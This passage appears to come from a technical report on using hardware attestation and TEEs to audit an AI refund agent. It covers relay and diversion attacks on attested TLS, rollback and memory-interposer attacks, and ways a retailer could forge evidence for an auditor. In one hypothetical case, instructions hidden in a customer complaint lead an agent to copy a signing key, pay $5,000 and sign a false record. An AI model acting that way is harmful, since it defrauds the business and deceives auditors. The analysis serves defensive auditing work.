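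*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) argues that openness of this kind improves on "naive trust" because a wider community can find problems. Its examples include binary transparency, in which a software maker records its releases in a public log, similar to the Certificate Transparency logs for website certificates. But publishing the code doesn't mean anyone competent has read it.

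Cloud machines add components that neither the retailer nor the auditor wrote. Sardar (2025), a researcher at TU Dresden, asked who signs the identity key of the virtual TPM in Microsoft Azure's confidential virtual machines, and who owns the secret behind it. If the cloud provider does both, it is also an endorser, and the auditor must trust it as well as the chip's manufacturer.

### When the operator supplies the answers

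The retailer knows its own software best, but if it supplies the reference values, a pass shows only that it runs software it chose. Suppose it builds a policy engine that pays every refund, with the digest c3b8, and adds c3b8 to the list as "policy engine 2.4, approved". When the server loads that engine, the chip signs a genuine quote and the verifier reports a pass.

The auditor can still learn something by running its own verifier with the retailer's list. If the retailer published the list in advance, it can't later claim to have run a build that isn't on it. Someone can also obtain c3b8 and examine it. If the retailer supplies the list and also runs the verifier, the auditor receives only the retailer's statement that the check passed. An auditor should therefore choose the nonce, receive the quote itself, and get the reference values from someone who has examined the software.

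Sokolov writes that hardware attestation still requires people to trust, among other things, that the verifier is independent. Some companies now offer independent verification as a service. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026) reports that DigiCert, which issues website certificates, will verify systems hosted in Google Cloud. DigiCert describes itself as a neutral third party, though it developed the service with Google over a year. It would be independent of the retailer, which matters most here, but less clearly of Google. The service would help the auditor much more if the retailer didn't choose the reference values.

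### A genuine quote from the wrong machine

A quote can pass all these checks and still come from a different machine than the one the auditor meant to reach. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys and the server normally proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds a quote, so the client can learn what software the server runs before sending anything confidential.

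*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two attested TLS protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft. Both send the quote in place of the usual certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but doesn't verify which server it is. An attacker could therefore mount a diversion attack, redirecting the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. The attack does the most harm if someone has compromised even one such TEE, because connections meant for sound machines can end up there.

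In the formal model in Sardar (2025), the evidence kept its integrity and the attestation keys stayed protected in both protocols, but neither protocol authenticated the server or tied the evidence to the particular connection. The tested version of RA-TLS also failed to show that the evidence was fresh.

Cloud customers worry about diversion because it could expose their data. An auditor's concern is that the retailer itself might divert requests. It could keep one server with the approved policy engine for auditors, which would produce only genuine quotes, and send customers' complaints to another server that runs something else.

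### Seven ways to tie a quote to a connection

*Intra-handshake.fail*, a separate paper by Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, deals with relay attacks, in which the client accepts a genuine quote from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another, which need not run the approved software. The usual defence is to put something from the connection into a field of the quote that the server's software can fill in.

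The researchers modelled seven values for this field with ProVerif, a program that analyses mathematical models of protocols. In all seven models, the quote is sent during the handshake.

| Value in the quote | Products and drafts that use it |
|---|---|
| 1. A nonce the client sends in any TLS handshake | Meta's AI, as of April 2026 |
| 2. A separate nonce for the attestation | none named |
| 3. A value derived from the client's first message | none named |
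| 4. The server's public key | none named |
| 5. Values 2 and 3 together | none named |
| 6. Values 2 and 4 together | Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
| 7. Values 2, 3 and 4 together | a version of the IETF draft |

The table combines the September list by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues with the earlier entry for Meta in Sardar (2026), *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*. None of the seven prevented relay attacks. TLS derives its keys in stages, and the key that encrypts application data comes last. A quote sent during the handshake is made before that key exists, so it can't cover the key. The researchers also argue that tying a quote to a connection requires a secret that the two ends share.

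Some methods are easier to defeat than others. A quote that covers only a nonce isn't tied to the server's end of the connection. If it also covers the server's public key, an attacker needs the matching private key. This flaw is listed in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The entry concerns Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on several parties' data. As Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina explain in *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI uses attested TLS to connect to a confidential virtual machine.

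Sources disagree about how hard it is to obtain the private key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, which covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, says exploitation requires physical access or advanced attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues say the flaw matters even without physical access, because the key could also leak through weak random numbers, faulty software or malicious set-up. Kolga and Albers (2026), in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, agree at least that the key is the weak point. This dispute matters less for the auditor, because the retailer may have physical access anyway. If the retailer can also log in to the virtual machine as an administrator, it may be able to copy the key without attacking the hardware.

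The researchers first told a vendor about the flaw in October 2025. Cocos AI published an advisory the following March. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium's implementation was archived and the IETF draft was withdrawn. In September, Privasys, another vendor, switched two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues think Contrast and Meta's system are still vulnerable. Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system without finding the relay problem, and Sardar points out that the audit didn't use formal methods.

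### The replies and the search for a remedy

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the research broke a way of combining protocols and left the hardware and remote attestation intact. This describes the finding fairly. Van Lare recommends attesting the TEE before any connection exists, giving a secret only to TEEs that pass, and using that secret to set up the connection. Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells this approach.

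A machine that can't pass attestation would then never receive the secret. Van Lare also claims that diversion becomes impossible, but this is too strong, because a second genuine TEE with the same software would also pass. Whoever hands out the secret still has to decide which machines may have it, and the secret has to reach the right TEE safely.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the client also verify which organisation a machine belongs to. It argues that diversion is a threat only when the connection reaches a machine that can feasibly be physically attacked, and that a guarantee of the machine's affiliation rules this out. This works for a customer who trusts the named organisation. If that organisation were the retailer, the auditor would know only that the machine belonged to the party with the strongest reason to tamper with it.

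Identifying individual machines is another option. NCC Group (2025), which also reviewed Meta's system, considered hardware attacks infeasible "as long as transparency logs include device IDs". An auditor could keep a list of the retailer's approved chips and reject quotes from any others. Someone would have to supply a trustworthy list, and participants in the IETF discussion have asked how a client would get one. Even with the list, the auditor couldn't detect customers' requests going to a server it never checks.

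In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), the client sends its opening message, then holds the rest until it has checked evidence about the server's contribution to the key exchange. If the check fails, the client drops them. The attestation runs alongside the ordinary handshake, so the TLS software needs no changes.

The IETF has set up a working group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), to standardise a remedy. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires fresh evidence for each connection and formal analysis alongside the specification. The IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026) adds that attestation should complement the usual server authentication, not replace it, which addresses the cause of the diversion attacks.

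The group hadn't chosen a protocol by late September 2026. It had adopted only the document on use cases, and the drafts for attestation during and after the handshake were both still individual proposals. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues want developers to move to attestation after the handshake, when the final key exists. In April, Sardar reported no known attacks on that approach. Sardar co-wrote the draft that proposes it, and the abstract of Sardar's talk, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, describes the formal analysis of the approach as still under way.

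### What a pass leaves open

Even if the auditor has a sound quote from the right machine, current reference values and an independent verifier, the quote describes the software as it was when the server loaded it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in confidential virtual machines, describes remote attestation as a way to verify a workload's initial state. A new nonce shows that the chip has just signed the quote, but the measurements inside may date from when the server started, possibly weeks earlier.

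A policy engine's behavior can change in three weeks, even inside a TEE. An attacker might exploit a flaw in the running engine. If the approved engine reads its refund limit from a database, an employee could also raise the limit from $500 to $5,000 without changing any measurement. Keylime, which Sokolov compares with his own system, repeatedly checks TPM quotes against reference values. Such checks can reveal a newly loaded program if the kernel measures it, but not a change to a program already in memory. To cover the refund limit, the engine would have to measure every new set of rules before using it, or accept only rules signed by someone independent.

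Another common gap is the AI model. A quote covers the model's weights, the large files of numbers that training produces, only if software on the server measures them. That software must also load exactly the data it measured. If it reads the file once to compute the digest and again to load the model, whoever controls the disk could swap the file in between. A compressed copy of the same model has a different digest, so it needs its own reference value. If the retailer sends its prompts to a model on another company's servers, a quote from the retailer's machine can't cover the weights.

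Developers often publish a model card, which describes a model's training and intended use, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described.

Even when the weights are the right ones, much of the agent's behaviour remains undetermined. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish a model from an agent, which also has a system prompt (its standing instructions), tools and credentials, any of which can change while the weights stay the same. The same weights can also produce different answers to the same complaint, because the software usually picks words partly at random. Sokolov writes that an auditor would need the settings and state of the random number generator, and the same numerical software and hardware behaviour, to reproduce an answer exactly. Small differences in the order of calculations can change the result.

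Approved code can also contain mistakes. If the policy engine reads "1,200" as 1, it will approve a $1,200 refund under a $500 limit, and its digest will still match the approved one. Reproducible builds let people look for such mistakes but don't detect them automatically.

The policy may be inadequate even if the code is correct. For example, a rule that checks each refund separately allows two payments of $450 on the same order. Whether that is acceptable depends on the retailer, its customers or the law, and can't be determined by measurement.

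A pass also does not show that anyone authorised a particular action. According to Sokolov, this is true even if the check of the platform is perfect. Otsuka and colleagues make a similar point about workload identity, which gives each running program a short-lived credential after checking it. The credential shows that a trusted program is at the other end of a connection, but not what the program will do next. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, who study the security of attestation, also warn against treating a successful check as proof that an agent is under effective control. They add that someone must be able to attribute the agent's actions and to intervene.

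### Attesting what an agent can do

These limits matter when one company's agent decides whether to work with another company's agent. A2A, an open protocol that Google published in 2025, lets each agent publish an Agent Card that declares its capabilities and how to authenticate to it, which other agents use to decide whether to delegate a task. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, warn that delegation through A2A gives agents real authority to use systems and data without cryptographically verifiable accountability.

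Capability attestation would support such declarations with evidence. A narrow example is McCann's certificates that a piece of agent software can't act on the outside world by itself. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe ARIA, a model that records each delegation between agents as a separate relationship that others can verify cryptographically. In the refund example, a useful statement would be that the agent can issue refunds of up to $500 and has no other way to move money.

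The platform's identity supports only part of that statement. A quote could show that the server loaded the approved policy engine, the $500 rules and a specific list of tools. But what the agent can do also depends on permissions that other companies' systems enforce. Two servers with identical measurements would have different capabilities if the payment provider gave one a key limited to $500 and the other a key with no limit. The retailer could also ask the provider to raise the limit after the auditor's check, and nothing on the server would change.

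The payment provider would have to sign its own statement listing which keys can issue refunds and up to what amount. It would need an expiry date, since permissions change. The claim that the agent has no other way to move money is harder to support, because a list of known credentials doesn't rule out a forgotten one.

A complete list of capabilities might still not show what they allow in combination. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that a series of individually authorised steps can lead to an outcome that no one anticipated when authorising each step. An agent allowed to read customers' addresses and send email, for example, could email the whole address list to a stranger using only tools the retailer had approved.

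## Joining governance proofs to hardware attestation

Suppose the auditor asks about the $900 refund, and the retailer sends a quote and a record. The quote is fresh and has the register at 70bd, so the server loaded the genuine policy engine and the $500 rules. The record lists the refund as denied by the policy engine, and its signature is valid. But someone at the retailer wrote the record on a laptop and signed it with a copy of the server's key. The quote is accurate about the server, but it doesn't prove that the record came from the policy engine the server loaded.

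An attestation quote is also of little use without records. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, argues that a chain of agents running in TEEs "remains unauditable" if it leaves no tamper-evident records. For example, an auditor might learn that the right policy engine was loaded throughout March, but not which refunds it denied.

Sokolov compares the two kinds of evidence to an aircraft's flight recorder and its crew's logbook. The manufacturer seals the recorder, it runs throughout the flight, and an independent investigator opens it afterwards. People trust it because the crew doesn't control how it is made or read. An agent's own signed records are more like the logbook, which the crew writes. Sokolov proposes keeping the signed records to show who authorised what, and using attestation as the sealed recorder.

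The comparison is right about who should control the evidence, but it overstates what attestation records. A flight recorder takes readings from the aircraft during the flight, whereas a quote covers only the software that a machine loaded, so it doesn't show $900 leaving an account. To get closer to evidence of the payment, the retailer can put the record's digest into the quote, keep the signing key in a TEE, or keep the payment credential there as well.

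### Putting the record's digest into the quote

The field that attested TLS uses to tie a quote to a connection can hold a record's digest instead. With invented digests, the refund would go like this:

1. The auditor sends a nonce, 5a17.
2. The policy engine denies the $900, and the recorder computes the digest of the record, d41c.
3. The recorder combines them: H(d41c || 5a17) = 0e66.
4. The TPM signs a quote that contains 0e66 and the register value, 70bd.
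5. The auditor recomputes 0e66 from the record and the nonce, then checks the rest of the quote as usual.

If the retailer later changes the record, its digest no longer produces 0e66, and the retailer can't alter the signed quote to match. The auditor therefore knows that this exact record existed when the TPM signed the quote, and that the machine had loaded the approved software by then.

However, the TPM, like a hardware security module, signs whatever value it receives, so the administrator could get a genuine quote for a false denial. Putting the digest into the quote protects a record against later changes but does very little to show that the record was true.

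The nonce also establishes only the earliest time the quote could have been made. The retailer could keep a nonce from March and use it in December to get a quote for a rewritten record. To rule this out, the auditor has to receive the quote, or a digest of it, soon after the decision.

### Sokolov's experiment

Sokolov's 2026 experiment with an emulated TPM checked a stand-in measurement for an AI model and also tested this method. Sokolov made up a record of an agent's action, hashed its outcome together with a fresh nonce, and had the emulator sign a quote containing the result. A small program, used in place of a full verifier, checked the signature and the value in the quote and compared the registers with a saved good state.

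Sokolov's scheme gives each action two verdicts. One comes from the record and the rules, and can be authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. The other comes from the quote:

- Attested means that the platform matches its reference values.
- Contested means that the quote is genuine but the platform doesn't match.
- Expired means that the evidence is out of date.

There are nine possible combinations. The made-up record was always authorised, so the experiment covered three of them, plus a forgery.

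| What the checking program received | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Good state and a fresh nonce | Attested | The signature was valid and the registers matched |
| A different digest in the model's register | Contested | The signature was valid but the registers didn't match |
| The first quote again, in reply to a new nonce | Expired | The nonce check failed |
| A forged outcome with the first quote | Rejected before any verdict | The outcome didn't match the signed value |

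Sokolov considers the combination of authorised and contested the most important, because the logbook looks clean while the sealed recorder disagrees.

The main caveat is that the experiment gave no hardware guarantee, because the TPM was an emulator. Sokolov lists four further caveats:

- The checking program didn't examine manufacturers' certificates, so it couldn't have told the emulator from a real chip.
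- The record was artificial.
- Sokolov hadn't yet tested how the verdicts correspond to those of a real verifier.
- The experiment tested each verdict in only one way. For "contested", Sokolov changed a stand-in digest and didn't measure a real model file.

A second paper, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026), deals with the missing verifier. Sokolov sent quotes from the same kind of emulator to Veraison, the open-source verifier, with the record's digest in a register instead of the free field. Veraison returned "affirming" for the good record and "contraindicated" both for a record with a different outcome and for a quote with one altered byte.

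To get these results, Sokolov gave Veraison a reference value that already included the expected outcome. Nobody knows a refund agent's decisions in advance, so in practice a verifier would have to recompute the register from the list of records. In return, each new record would extend a chain that the retailer couldn't rewind without restarting the server.

The experiment also exposed a flaw in Veraison, which accepted an old quote when Sokolov replayed it. Veraison issues a nonce for each session, but the component for this type of TPM quote never compared that nonce with the one inside the quote. Veraison still repeated the session nonce in the signed result, which made it look as if it had checked freshness. Sokolov read the source code and found the same omission in Veraison's other TPM component, while the three components for other platforms did compare the nonces.

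Sokolov's repair is one line of code and a short rule, and with both in place Veraison rejected the replayed quote. Sokolov reported the flaw in June. In July, a contributor proposed a change that makes the quote's nonce available for checking and adds tests, but omits the rule that compares the two values. Using an emulator matters less here, because the flaw is in the verifier's code and would also affect quotes from a real TPM.

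### Releasing the signing key only to approved software

The administrator could get a false denial into a quote because the TPM accepts values from any program with enough rights. A stronger design runs the policy engine and the recorder in a TEE and makes the signing key available only there.

The policy engine needs protection as well as the recorder, because an unprotected engine can send the recorder false decisions. In *EmLog*, Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis (2017) built a recorder inside a TEE on a small Arm development board. It handled 430 to 625 entries per second and used about five times the storage of an unprotected log. The entries came from the ordinary operating system, and Shepherd and colleagues don't try to protect new entries after an attacker takes over that system. If the policy engine and the recorder run in the same confidential virtual machine, decisions pass between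 them in memory that the host can't reach.

Attestation-gated key release then gets the signing key to the right software:

1. The confidential virtual machine starts and creates a temporary key pair.
2. A key broker, the program that holds the signing key, sends a nonce.
3. The virtual machine returns a quote that covers its measurements, the nonce and the temporary public key.
4. The broker checks the quote and looks for the measurements on its list of approved software.
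5. If they are on the list, the broker encrypts the signing key with the temporary public key, so only that virtual machine can decrypt it.

If the retailer starts a version of the policy engine that pays every refund, the broker doesn't release the signing key, so the recorder can't sign anything. Each signature is therefore evidence that approved software made the record. If the broker's list also covers the rules, the signature is evidence that the software used the approved ones. The auditor doesn't need a separate attestation quote for every refund, because the broker checked the software when the virtual machine started.

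This holds only if nobody else has the key. A retailer that runs the broker can add its own software to the list or send the key to a laptop. The auditor, or someone else independent of the retailer, should control the list, and the broker should generate the key itself so that the retailer never has a copy. Removing a faulty policy engine from the list stops the broker from releasing the key to it again, but machines already running it keep the key until someone stops them.

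In a simpler arrangement, the recorder creates its own signing key pair inside the TEE and puts the public key in a quote. No broker ever holds the private key. But if the private key exists only in memory, it is lost whenever the virtual machine stops, and the auditor has to keep track of a new public key after each restart.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* argues for a broker because machines start and stop all the time and some secrets have to outlive them. The company, which sells such a system, gives the example of a developer that licenses an AI model to a customer. The customer receives encrypted weights, and the broker releases the decryption key only to a TEE running a specific version of specific code. The broker runs in a confidential virtual machine.

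Key release makes the record much better evidence of what the policy engine decided, but it doesn't tie the payment to that decision. If the credential for the payment service is on an ordinary server, the retailer can let the approved policy engine deny the $900 payment, keep the signed denial, and make the payment anyway.

### Keeping the payment credential there too

The retailer can close this gap by moving the payment credential into the same confidential virtual machine and keeping the agent outside. A refund then takes the following path:

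1. The agent sends a proposal to the policy engine.
2. If the amount is over $500, the recorder signs a denial and the virtual machine sends nothing to the payment service.
3. If the amount is within the limit, the recorder signs and saves an approval.
4. The virtual machine sends the payment over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.
5. The recorder signs the payment service's answer.

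A denial now also shows that this virtual machine didn't pay, because the program that signed the denial also holds the payment credential and uses it only after an approval. Rhodes and Kang's Proof of Execution also gives the credential to a single component, but the auditor has to trust the retailer not to give it to any other. In the design described here, the hardware and the key broker keep the administrator from getting the credential. Similarly, *Agent Flight Recorder* lists attesting the agent's tool gateway in a TEE as future work, to support the claim that the log is complete.

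The host still carries the virtual machine's network traffic, so it could redirect a payment request to a fake payment service. The log would then show a $300 refund that the customer never received. To prevent this, the measured software should include the identity of the real service's certificate and reject any other certificate.

The harder problem is that the retailer still owns the account, so a copied credential or a manual payment would bypass this design, as it would Proof of Execution. The payment provider would have to check the quote itself, issue a new credential directly to the virtual machine, and tell the auditor about every other way to pay from the account. The auditor could then support the claim that no refund over $500 left the account. Without the provider's help, the claim would cover only refunds that this virtual machine paid.

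Another practical drawback is that the retailer can't pay any refunds if attestation fails. An emergency credential would solve this but would also bypass the policy engine, so the provider should report each use to the auditor.

The retailer can also cheat customers by paying too little. It controls the host, so it can block a proposed $300 refund before it reaches the policy engine. The recorder then has nothing to sign, and only the customer's own copy of the complaint shows that the record is incomplete.

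### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a working system that combines several of these ideas. It is for developers who offer an AI agent as an online service and claim that it uses a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, actions and replies. Users can't see whether the guardrail is running, so the system lets a developer prove that it is without revealing the agent's private instructions.

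Jin and colleagues' system runs in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud TEEs. They trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys, so Amazon is the root of trust.

The measured part consists of a small Linux system, the guardrail, and a local server that is the agent's only route to a language model. This lets the guardrail examine every input, tool call and output. The developer's agent loads after the measurement, so its contents stay private. In the tests, the agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program, with GPT-5.1 as its language model.

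For each message x and reply r, the enclave produces a signed statement containing its own measurement and

d = H(x, r)

The user computes the expected measurement from the published code, recomputes the digest d from the conversation, and traces the signature back to Amazon. The signature connects the reply to the guardrail's code because only the measured program is supposed to fill in d, whereas a TPM would accept a digest from any program with enough rights.

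One of the guardrails was Llama Guard 3, an AI model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It ran on another company's servers, so the measurement covers the program that calls the model but not the model's weights.

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification caught every change, as one would expect, since each change affects a digest or a signature. None of the tests had the agent attack the guardrail from inside the enclave.

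They also measured the delay. ToxicChat and FacTool-KBQA are sets of test questions, and Loki is a guardrail that checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing the reply, ToxicChat | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing the reply, FacTool-KBQA | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |
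| Making the signed statement | none | 98 ms | |
| Checking it | none | 5 ms | |

The average overhead was 34%, mostly from encryption and from routing network traffic through proxies. Response times varied widely (the standard deviation for ToxicChat replies in the enclave was 1,663 ms), so the individual percentages are rough. The enclave also needed a larger machine, because the whole system has to fit in memory. That machine cost $0.192 per hour (about $140 a month), compared with $0.0104 per hour (about $8 a month) for a small ordinary server.

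Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as a proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. The guardrail's code is public, so a malicious developer can also practise against it until harmful content gets through. In their example, a financial news agent gives users misleading advice and still presents a valid proof. They suggest that users insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and recommends.

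The $500 limit is less vulnerable to this problem because wording doesn't affect whether 900 is more than 500. Proof that a simple, exact rule ran is therefore more useful than proof that an unreliable classifier did.

In the chat version of the system, the signed digest covers only the reply, not the user's message. A genuine reply of "Yes, you can have a refund" could therefore come from a conversation about a different order.

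### When the agent shares the recorder's TEE

A TEE isolates the programs inside it from everything outside, but not from one another. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, where the agent runs in the same enclave as the guardrail. If the agent can run arbitrary commands there, it may be able to bypass the guardrail.

The same mistake would be worse for the refund agent. Suppose the retailer runs the agent, the policy engine and the recorder in one confidential virtual machine with the same rights. Instructions hidden in a customer's complaint lead the agent to run a script. The script copies the signing key, uses the payment credential to send $5,000, and signs a record of a $50 refund. The next quote still passes because the measured programs haven't changed. The auditor may trust the false record more than an ordinary log entry, because the broker released the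 key only to approved software.

Confidential AI has a related problem with key release. Its attestation covers the software a machine starts with but not the containers it launches later, so two containers on the same machine have the same attestation. A broker that relied on this alone could give one container's secrets to another. The attestation therefore has to include an identifier for each workload. Kubernetes normally supplies these identities, but Confidential AI treats the Kubernetes control software as hostile, so its own system has to establish them.

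Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load text instructions, but no executable code, into the enclave. For the refund agent, the simplest remedy is to run the agent outside the TEE and let it send proposals through one narrow channel. If the auditor also needs to know which agent ran, the retailer can put the agent in a second confidential virtual machine with its own measurement and no access to the recorder's keys.

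Restricting what an agent can run is harder if it can pick up new tools while it works. Zhou points out that an agent's program file doesn't change when it adds a tool, so measuring the program won't reveal the addition. Zhou proposes giving each agent a certificate that contains a digest of its complete list of tools, and blocking its access if the current list has a different digest. For closed-source tools, the digest covers only the public description, so the supplier could change what the tool does without changing the digest.

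### When the host restores old state

A TEE protects memory, but the host usually controls the disk. Encrypting the recorder's saved data stops the retailer from reading or editing it, but the retailer can still restore an old disk image, as it could with an ordinary log.

*Rollbaccine* (2025) describes a rollback attack, in which an attacker restores a TEE's disk to an earlier state. If the attacker crashes the TEE first, which clears its memory, the TEE can't distinguish the attack from an ordinary crash when it restarts. In the paper's example, a program limits wrong password attempts, and the attacker gets unlimited guesses by repeatedly restoring the disk to its state before an attempt was counted.

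Suppose the refund agent's rules allow one refund per order. The policy engine pays $450 on an order and records the refund on disk. The retailer then stops the virtual machine, restores the disk to its state from an hour earlier, and restarts the machine. The software is unchanged, so the quote passes and the broker releases the keys. The policy engine finds no earlier refund and pays another $450. The log contains only the second payment, with a valid signature from approved software.

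One defence is a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down:

1. The recorder raises the counter from 41 to 42.
2. It saves its encrypted data with the number 42 inside.
3. After a restart, it compares the number in the data with the counter.

If the retailer restores the older data, the recorder reads 41 from the disk and 42 from the counter, and stops. A crash between the first two steps produces the same mismatch, so an honest retailer needs a recovery procedure, preferably one that someone independent supervises.

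Ordinary hardware rarely has good counters. According to *CRISP* (2024), Intel offered counters to SGX enclaves on some processors, but they were too slow and limited to be practical. TPM counters are also slow and wear out fairly quickly. *CRISP* favors a counter built into a type of flash storage, which is faster and lasts longer.

Moving a workload to another machine creates a further problem, because the hardware counter stays on the old machine. TALOS, the system in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025), adds the old count to the new machine's counter. If the count doesn't load correctly, the workload stops.

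Confidential virtual machines have no monotonic counters, according to *CVM-Store*, so they need a trusted external party. *CVM-Store* groups operations into epochs and reports each one to that party. The host can still roll back to the last reported epoch. If the virtual machine waits for each report to finish, a crash loses at most one epoch, but if it keeps working in the meantime, a crash may lose two. A refund agent could tolerate the delay of reporting every approval and waiting for confirmation before paying, so that a rollback couldn't hide a refund already paid.

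The outside party could also be the auditor. If the auditor already receives the log's latest digest for anchoring, the recorder can fetch that digest after every restart and resume work only when its own log matches. This needs no special counter, but the virtual machine can't start while the auditor's server is unavailable.

A group of machines can share the job of guarding against rollback to avoid depending on one server. *CRISP* says that counter services such as ROTE and ADAM-CS perform better than hardware counters, but that their complexity discourages people from using them. *Rollbaccine* warns that in some systems, the machines that guard against rollback rely on their own disks, which an attacker can also roll back. If the retailer owned every machine in the group, it could roll them all back together.

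### Proving the computation instead

All of these designs depend on a chip manufacturer or a cloud provider. The main alternative is to prove the computation itself, or to repeat it. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular AI model produced a particular reply without revealing the model's weights. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that does this for a model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second, using 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time. Each proof is about 19 MB and takes around 17 seconds to check. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system that needs 92.5 seconds and about 6.4 cents to prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model, which is 41 to 50 times as long as running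 it. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge and could eventually leak the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg also notes that FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens and by default checks only one token of output. For a whole agent run, *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.74 seconds to prove one coding task and 0.28 seconds to check it. Re-execution avoids most of this extra computation, since someone with the weights runs the model again and compares the results. But the model must give the same output each time, and Zhou found that consistency varied by a factor of 5.8 across nine models. Both methods can show what a program computed without relying on special hardware, but neither would stop the retailer from paying $900 with another credential.

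## How the hardware root of trust has been broken

Every design that puts the policy engine or the recorder in a TEE relies on the chip to report accurately which software is running there and to keep the host out. Since the autumn of 2025, researchers have published several ways to defeat one or both of these protections on current Intel and AMD servers. Some attacks require opening the machine and installing a small device, while others require only control of the host's software. A retailer that owns its server has both kinds of access.

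The diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS are a separate problem, because they leave the hardware intact.

### What an attacker gains

Suppose the retailer runs the approved policy engine and the recorder in a confidential virtual machine. An independent key broker checks a quote from that machine before releasing the recorder's signing key. Attacks on the hardware can defeat this arrangement in different ways.

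With a stolen attestation key, the retailer can write any quote and sign it on a laptop, without a TEE. The quote can contain the measurement of the approved software and the auditor's latest nonce, and it will pass until verifiers stop accepting the key.

A retailer that forges a measurement still needs the chip. The retailer starts a virtual machine that pays every refund, and the chip signs a genuine quote containing the approved machine's measurement instead of the running machine's. The attestation key never leaves the hardware, so there is no stolen key to revoke.

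A compromised TEE can still produce an accurate quote. The chip may correctly measure the approved policy engine at start-up, but the retailer may then read the engine's memory or change what it does. Requesting another quote won't reveal this, because the new quote repeats the start-up measurement.

A stolen attestation key or a forged measurement would lead the broker to send the recorder's signing key to software that the retailer chose. If the retailer compromised the TEE after start-up, it might copy the signing key out of memory. Either way, the retailer could keep signing false denials on any computer after the attack ended. Revoking the attestation key wouldn't stop this unless the broker also retired the recorder's signing key.

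### What memory encryption leaves out

The physical attacks target the connection between the processor and its memory modules. On this connection the attacker installs an interposer, a small circuit board that can observe or interfere with the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but encryption alone doesn't provide integrity protection, which lets the processor detect altered data, or freshness protection, which lets it also detect data that was once correct but is now out of date.

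The refund agent's rule of one refund per order shows why freshness matters. Suppose the policy engine keeps each order's refund count in memory. The ciphertexts below are invented.

| Event | Correct count | Ciphertext in memory | What the policy engine reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order arrives | 0 | 4be2 | 0 |
| Engine pays $450, and the new count reaches memory | 1 | 90d7 | 1 |
| Engine pays $450, but the new count never reaches memory | 1 | 4be2 | 0 |

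In the last row, the old ciphertext decrypts correctly and the policy engine would pay a second $450. This has the same effect as restoring an old disk image, but it happens while the virtual machine is running. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

Server memory encryption is also deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore see when a value recurs, and can sometimes work out a secret by matching ciphertexts with known values, without breaking the encryption.

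*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, traces these weaknesses to a trade-off between memory size and protection. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers had stronger memory protection but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. To support up to 1 TB in the server version, Intel gave up the integrity guarantees and replay protection.

### Attacks that require physical access

The first two recent interposer attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, work on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before DDR5. According to Intel, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used WireTap's passive interposer to build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to the data they encrypt. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an active interposer to redirect protected addresses to other locations in memory, which gives the attacker read and write access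 to SGX-protected memory. Intel says both attacks can expose SGX attestation keys.

The Battering RAM interposer costs less than €50, according to KU Leuven. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it also compromises AMD SEV-SNP, and quotes the researchers as saying that it turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch". A memory check at start-up could therefore find nothing wrong. Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for BadRAM, an attack the same team published in 2024.

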